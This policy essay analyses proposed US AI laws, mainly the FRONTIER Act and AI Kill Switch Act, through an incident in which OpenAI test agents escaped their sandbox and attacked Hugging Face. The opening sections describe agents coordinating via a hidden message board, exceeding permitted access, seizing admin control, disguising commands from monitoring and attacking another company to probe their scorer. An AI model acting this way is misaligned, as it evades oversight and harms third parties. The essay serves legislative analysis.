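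According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file during a training run left a note for other agents in the software store. Others found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store in this way, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

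The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. Responders found that agents had taken over its administration. They blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the store, but the leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had a new board and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes the company as missing and failing to act on several warnings.

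On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level control in several of the company's computing clusters less than 13 hours after first getting access. An unreleased research model did most of this, with help from copies of GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards.

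METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research. Many of the 700 had tasks that could not be solved as intended. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, and that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

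METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's own account. The two reports agree on the main events, but both rely on records that OpenAI supplied.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents were behind the break-in. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

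OpenAI therefore took ten days from the alert to find the last known version running, even though no official had to persuade it to act and it had its own engineers, logs and machines. The delay is good evidence for the AI Kill Switch Act's standing duty, especially if CISA required companies to keep an inventory of running copies and practise shutting them down. The 13-hour takeover also shows that someone inside the company, or an automatic system, has to be able to shut a model down without waiting for the federal government.

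### When officials would have heard

If either bill had been in force, the deadline for telling the government would have depended on which event counted as an incident. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days.

| What OpenAI's staff had seen | FRONTIER Act deadline | AI Kill Switch Act deadline |
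|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: messages between agents and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: test agents using the software store to communicate | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents in control of the software store | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: the connection with Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

A report based on any of the first three events would have reached Commerce before the attack on 11 July. A report based on the last would have arrived up to two days after OpenAI told the public. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define the term. Most people would say that a model was out of control if it broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet. A company's lawyers might say that control was lost only when staff could no longer switch the model off. One sentence in the definition could settle which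 reading applies, and this incident is a strong argument for the first, wider one.

The bill also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The only exception is deception during a test designed to provoke it. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. ExploitGym is designed to test hacking, not deception, so the disguised commands could have counted under the bill even though they occurred during a test.

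An early report would have been useful even without an emergency order. OpenAI would almost certainly be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so the under secretary could have ordered an extra assessment by outside verifiers. If they had examined the software store in June, they might have realised what the message board was. Fifteen days is too long, since the agents finished the attack five days after regaining internet access.

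### Whether either secretary could have ordered a stop

The earliest realistic date for an order is 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Agents had taken control of one of the company's research clusters the day before, so the danger had not passed.

Section 8 would have applied to the research model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which seems likely because OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill covers internal use, and the agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. Proving the size of the risk would have been harder. Neither report describes any deaths or losses near $1 billion, and METR's finding about motive suggests that the agents were trying to get information rather than cause destruction. The secretary could have argued that agents with administrator access to another company's systems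 might cause enormous damage by accident, or that their next target might be a hospital network. A court might have accepted that argument, but a cautious secretary could reasonably have waited for better evidence.

The catastrophic-risk test is too strict for a first, short order. If an AI system breaks into another company by itself, that already shows its developer cannot contain it, regardless of how much damage it has done so far. Congress could let the secretary suspend such a model for seven days on that basis alone, and keep the catastrophic-risk test for longer suspensions.

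The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem. The agents' conduct closely matches its definition of lost control, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately testing a system for weaknesses, and the bill limits it to a "controlled environment". The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left that environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit and that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks. Because either argument could succeed, the bill is a poor basis for an emergency order.

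Oddly, the exclusion might also mean that the bill covers an agent asking for a missing file but not 700 agents attacking another company. The first notes and the first internet access, in May, came from training runs, which are not tests.

The drafters had a good reason to exclude tests, because a developer that had to report every model that misbehaved in a test would have a reason to run fewer of them. But developers sometimes test models with safeguards off, as OpenAI did, which makes a real escape during such a test especially dangerous. The bill text on the website of its sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its incident, so the drafters could not have had it in mind. They could now limit the exclusion to conduct whose effects stay inside the controlled environment.

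Another problem is that the AI Kill Switch Act focuses on systems that companies offer to others and may not cover unreleased models. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the research model had never been for sale. If the bill excludes unreleased models, the secretary could have suspended GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part in the attack and which customers were using with its normal safeguards, but not the research model, which led the attack. The four abilities in the bill also concern running a system and giving people access to it. They don't include stopping training, which OpenAI had to do on 25 July and which the FRONTIER Act expressly covers.

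In response to the incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A containment rule could require developers to isolate dangerous tests properly, which would do more to prevent a repeat than any power to stop the agents afterwards.

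### Investigators, money and referrals

The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary power to stop a model but few ways to find out whether it was dangerous. Unless later rules required more, an incident report would have to contain only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use. The bill gives Commerce no power to subpoena documents or question engineers under oath. For the largest developers, the department could partly make up for this by ordering an outside assessment and reading the unredacted results. For smaller developers, the department would depend mostly on what the companies chose to disclose. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for subpoenas, sworn testimony and investigations, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors could copy that part almost word for word.

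Staff could fill some of the gap by reporting what they know. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee who had seen the message board in May, report an incident to Commerce in confidence. But it would not protect employees from dismissal, so they would take a considerable risk by reporting.

The office that is supposed to read these reports would have a weak legal and financial basis. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary who would carry out much of the bill. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which makes it harder for the under secretary to resist a politically motivated order. The bill funds the office only through fees that cover the cost of registering large developers. This is not unusual,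 because Congress usually funds agencies through separate spending laws. But CISA already has staff and a budget, while the new office would have to license verifiers and write several sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

A shortage of experts would also affect the quality of emergency orders. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if the department has already published methods for making one. If it published none, it could keep a model offline for months without an assessment. The bill should set a deadline for publishing the methods.

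The secretary also has to learn of the danger. The bill requires only licensed verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary, within 72 hours of identifying it. Only very large developers have to hire a verifier, so a laboratory with no sales would not have one, however dangerous its model. The laboratory would still have to report incidents to the under secretary, who would have to review each report but would not have to pass it on. Congress could fix this without making small developers pay for verifiers by requiring the under secretary to send the secretary, within a day, any report that suggests an imminent catastrophe.

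## How proposals enter Congress and change there

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), while the FRONTIER Act has 74. The shorter bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protections and its funding for the office that would carry out the law. By November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. At each step the main bargaining point was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

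### Routes into Congress

Outside groups can write a complete model bill, but they need a member of Congress to sponsor it. The Center for AI Policy never found a public sponsor for either of its bills. Members copy more readily from laws that a state has already passed. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, some of the June draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois safety law have substantially the same provisions.

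Federal drafters can also learn from problems with state laws. Elon Musk's xAI complies with the California act by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only briefly, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. Illinois will require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being lenient. Under the June draft, a federal office would have licensed auditors and written conflict-of-interest rules for them.

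A discussion draft is a bill that members publish for comment before introducing it. It has no number and goes to no committee, so the sponsors can remove an unpopular provision without a vote. Critics also have a reason to suggest specific edits, because the sponsors may accept them.

Incidents make members more willing to sponsor bills. Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she decided to join him because of Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, a Republican cosponsor, Rep. Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That incident probably helped the bill's reception more than it shaped the text.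 The printed bill is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, which was too little time to draft a detailed emergency procedure. Commerce's improvised order against Anthropic in June is a more likely source for the procedure.

Hearings supply evidence that sponsors can cite, as Senator Romney and his colleagues did in 2024 with testimony from the previous year. A hearing can also change what a company does before any law passes. Nvidia announced its location checks for overseas cloud providers shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify.

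The remaining route is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass, as supporters of the Chip Security Act did with the defence bill. This gets the proposal a vote but doesn't guarantee that it passes. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

### From 269 pages to 74

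Obernolte had supported the moratorium, which would have replaced state AI laws with almost nothing. In the June draft, he accepted real federal duties for developers, and Trahan accepted broad preemption. The table compares the sponsors' summary of that draft, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, with the bill they introduced.

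| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |
| Register of developers | None | Public, for large developers and above |
| Whistleblowers | Protection against retaliation | No protection |
| Federal office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029 | New under secretary, with no money set aside |
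| Verifiers' immunity | Loss from any model they have audited | Loss from catastrophic risks |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" AI model development | Those on three subjects |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |
| Other matters | Workforce, cybersecurity, research | None |

Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy had criticised the draft for exempting laboratories with no revenue. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, he welcomes the new base tier and guesses that the workforce, cybersecurity and research sections were there to attract votes.

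Committee boundaries may explain some of the cuts. Trahan's office calls the July bill an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it only to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Whistleblower protection is employment law, and Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025, where it has not advanced since. Restoring the protection might therefore require another committee chairman's agreement.

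Commentators disagree about how much the July bill lost. Parshall calls the whistleblower section the best-designed part of the June draft. Bullock thinks it was weak because it protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, whom California law already protects. It would not have covered an engineer who reported a grave danger that broke no law. Bullock's criticism seems right, since nothing about the agents' message board at OpenAI was obviously illegal when staff first noticed it. The Senate counterpart to Obernolte's separate bill would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, and Congress would do better to copy that text than to restore the June version.

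Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly wrong about incidents, which employees could report through the confidential channel.

### What the states would lose

The three-year freeze in the June draft covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training, fine-tuning and testing before release. A state could still have regulated how people used AI, and laws that apply to everyone would have stayed in force.

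Bullock doubted that courts would read the freeze as narrowly as some of its defenders claimed, because judges often look at a law's effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court did not let California use a ban on selling certain pork to get around a federal law that stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses. Bullock thought that if courts reasoned the same way here, the freeze would almost certainly cover a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also cover chatbot laws that protect children, if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

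He judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance as written. He worried most that it would block laws states had yet to pass, because the need for them might become obvious in 2027 or 2028. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting that displaced only state rules on the same subjects.

The July bill comes close to that exchange. Section 9 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets.

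The word "new" creates needless doubt. California could argue that its act imposes no new obligation because it was already in force. A developer would cite the sponsors' summary in response.

A more serious problem is that the bill could block state requirements before the federal ones take effect. Section 9 has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have at least a year to publish a federal safety framework and arrange their first audit. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement throughout 2027, when no federal one would be in force. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has asked the sponsors to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready.

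Parshall also warns that if a court strikes down the federal disclosure duties, for instance on free-speech grounds, the states might remain barred from a field that Congress no longer regulates. Nothing in the bill links preemption to those duties. The June freeze would at least have ended. Adding a sentence that suspends section 9 whenever the matching federal duty is not in force would fix both problems.

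### Would a strict-liability law survive?

If a state adopted the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the July text would probably not override its main rule, which would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes no matter how careful they had been. Section 9 doesn't mention tort law or damages, and a requirement to compensate victims is not a disclosure, auditing or incident reporting requirement.

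The exceptions in section 9 would help the state little, because they protect general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and the ARCH Act does target them. The act would therefore survive only if courts read the list of three subjects narrowly.

Section 9 also uses the word "requirement", so a developer could cite *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred negligence and strict-liability suits over them. But even if damages count as a requirement, Section 9 would bar them only if they concerned one of the three subjects.

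The developer could also argue that strict liability conflicts with the purpose of the federal law. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, even though the statute expressly preserved common-law liability, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would assess whether a model's benefits exceed its catastrophic risk, and the developer could say that a state must not penalise a model that passes. This argument is weaker than Honda's because strict liability doesn't forbid the developer to release the model, and nothing in the bill exempts verified models from claims.

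The institute's other model bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, is more open to challenge. A developer could plausibly argue that the bill's rules on test records and the independence of testers are state obligations on disclosure and auditing. If the developer won, victims could still demand documents under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, but they would lose the special penalty for missing records.

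The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, so judges could have imposed strict liability by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous, as Gabriel Weil wants. If a state legislature had made the same declaration by statute, the statute might have been classed as a law on AI development and frozen for three years. In July the sponsors removed most of that risk by narrowing the list of subjects, but they also dropped the protection for common-law remedies. They could resolve the remaining uncertainty by adding that section 9 does not affect civil liability for harm. Even then, the verifiers' immunity would override state law, so victims could usually sue only the developer.

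### A floor instead of a ceiling

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn section 9 into a federal floor, overriding only state laws less protective than the bill. In the July bill, federal law is a ceiling that states can't exceed within the three subjects. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan also wants to widen incident reporting and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

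Someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill that failed this year, allowed 15 days for incident reports, five times as long as the FRONTIER Act allows. But it also required some chatbot companies to publish child-protection plans and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. If a court judged such a law as a whole, it would have to weigh the longer deadline against the right to sue. Comparing each provision with its federal counterpart would be simpler, and would let a state keep its whistleblower rule while the federal deadline replaced the state's.

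A federal floor would override only weaker state rules, so it offers developers very little. A company that meets a strict federal rule will usually satisfy a weaker state rule as well, and the stricter state rules that developers want to escape would remain. Obernolte's reluctance is therefore unsurprising. A fairer exchange might combine July's short list of subjects with June's three-year limit, and count the three years from when the federal rules take effect. States could regulate those subjects again if Congress failed to keep the rules up to date.

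### Supporters, opponents and money

Opposition to the June freeze crossed party lines in the states. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court. One of them was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he was still objecting to a three-year limit at a panel on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The July bill has no such limit, so his objection applies even more strongly to the three subjects it covers. But Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly what the July list covers.

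Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued on the same panel that companies need one standard across all 50 states. The association's economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the value of displacing three frontier safety laws.

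Schruers has a stronger case when he says that conflicting rules hurt small firms most, but this too has little to do with frontier laws. Almost no small firm trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. The burden on frontier developers would grow if state rules began to conflict, which gives those developers a reason to seek a federal bargain soon.

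Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle any direct conflicts without a special preemption clause.

The July rewrite won over several critics of the draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because of the freeze, but called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Bullock called the new text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise from nine organisations, including Bullock's institute, AVERI and the advocacy group Encode AI. None of the nine is a frontier developer, and CCIA isn't among them.

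Endorsements are better evidence that a bill has a coalition behind it than that the bill is good. Fathom, another of the nine, campaigns for a competitive market of independent verifiers, which the bill would create. Parshall, whose statement the sponsors published, had offered to help them with the text. Groups that got changes made to a bill also have a reason to praise it. But Encode AI, AVERI and Bullock all said publicly that the bill still had flaws, which makes their support more believable.

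Lobbying records give only a partial picture of this process. Lobbyists must report every quarter who paid them, how much, and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took, and a discussion draft has no bill number to report. Some of the clearest evidence of industry influence concerns finished decisions. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and since the midterms Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists, according to Lau and colleagues.

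The sides are easier to see in election spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single national framework, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. That is about 22 times the $900,000 that the Center for AI Policy needed to reopen. Money for safety advocacy has grown since the center closed, though much of the new money comes from a company that the laws would regulate.

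### Why chips unite and liability divides

Chip-tracking bills can win votes from both China hawks, who want to keep American chips from the Chinese military, and safety advocates, who want officials to know where large numbers of chips are. The main costs fall on Nvidia, its distributors and foreign buyers. American AI developers lose little, and may gain if Chinese competitors find chips harder to get.

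The November scandal over Huang's ties to a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed strengthened the alliance. Lau and colleagues report that a revised AI Overwatch Act then circulated with a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, instead of the earlier version's 18-month ban. But the alliance depends on the checks applying abroad. A domestic register would put the cost on American developers, and many hawks would probably leave the alliance.

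Liability puts the cost on American developers from the start. A lawmaker who sees them as the country's best hope against China may think a large damages award would help China. Many Republicans also distrust lawsuits in general, while others distrust technology companies more. Josh Hawley sponsors a liability bill with a Democrat, and Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a Republican proposal that would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The full name of Blackburn's bill also refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos", so a Republican bill can combine a duty of care with preemption of state laws.

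Developers also disagree about liability, with OpenAI supporting the Illinois liability shield and Anthropic opposing it. Among people who want strong safety rules, Weil would rely mainly on strict liability, Ramakrishnan would not, and supporters of private verifiers accept immunity for them in order to get the work done. Negotiators can leave arguments over chip-tracking methods, such as audits or timing checks, to the commerce secretary, but it is much harder to write a liability law without deciding who pays.

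### The White House

Trump has consistently opposed state AI laws, but has become more willing to have his administration examine models. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which a state House committee had approved without dissent, and the bill died in the state Senate. In March the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

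None of this was a statute, and EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also shows that pressure can change state law without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI act with a lighter one before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original.

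After the Mythos announcement, officials began to take national-security risks more seriously. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary pre-release reviews, with the National Security Agency leading tests of frontier models' hacking abilities. Ten days later, Commerce issued its export order against Anthropic. In the September accord, six company heads accepted internal and external auditors, and the White House later gave them until 31 December to hire the external ones.

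The accord resembles the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act but lacks the force of law. A company that withdrew would face the president's displeasure but no statutory penalty, and the next president could ignore the accord. It might still help the bill, because a developer that has already hired auditors has less to lose from a law requiring them and would gain if its rivals had to hire them too. But opponents could also cite the accord to argue that legislation is unnecessary.

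Section 8 may be harder for Trump to accept. It would require him to use the bill's emergency procedure, with its hearings and time limits, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The order, the export letter and the accord all leave him more freedom. He could therefore veto the bill even if he likes its audits and preemption.

### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. From January, Trahan won't need Obernolte's support to pass a bill in the House, so she can propose a floor. To become law, the bill would still need the votes of four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. If he vetoed it and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican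 senators to override the veto. A floor therefore makes the bill easier to pass in the House but probably harder to enact.

Democrats have not settled who will handle AI. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Without such a body, a bill that combined chip rules, liability and emergency powers would have to go through several committees, and each could remove a part. This favours separate bills, even though the three measures would work better together.

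Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before this session ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He has said the bill "can be done in a lame duck session", according to Broadband Breakfast. That is possible but unlikely, because the bill was still in committee in late November and Republicans control the calendar until the new Congress meets. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and would reject any preemption that stopped states from going further. If he and Trahan both introduce frontier bills in January, Democrats will have to choose one or merge them, and also decide whether Commerce or Homeland Security should have the power to stop a model.

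The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House may help keep some Republicans involved. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members have joined. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's partner on the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess incidents quickly through its members' contacts in industry and government. It can't approve bills or issue subpoenas, so in an incident like the one at Hugging Face it would depend on what the company chose to disclose.

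In a published roadmap, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asks for compulsory incident reports, government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and AI liability rules. Business support for the halting power and liability rules could reassure Republicans who see them as attacks on industry. As reported, though, the proposed power covers deployment, and the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had never been deployed. Members of Congress who take up the roadmap would need to extend the power to internal use, as the FRONTIER Act already does.
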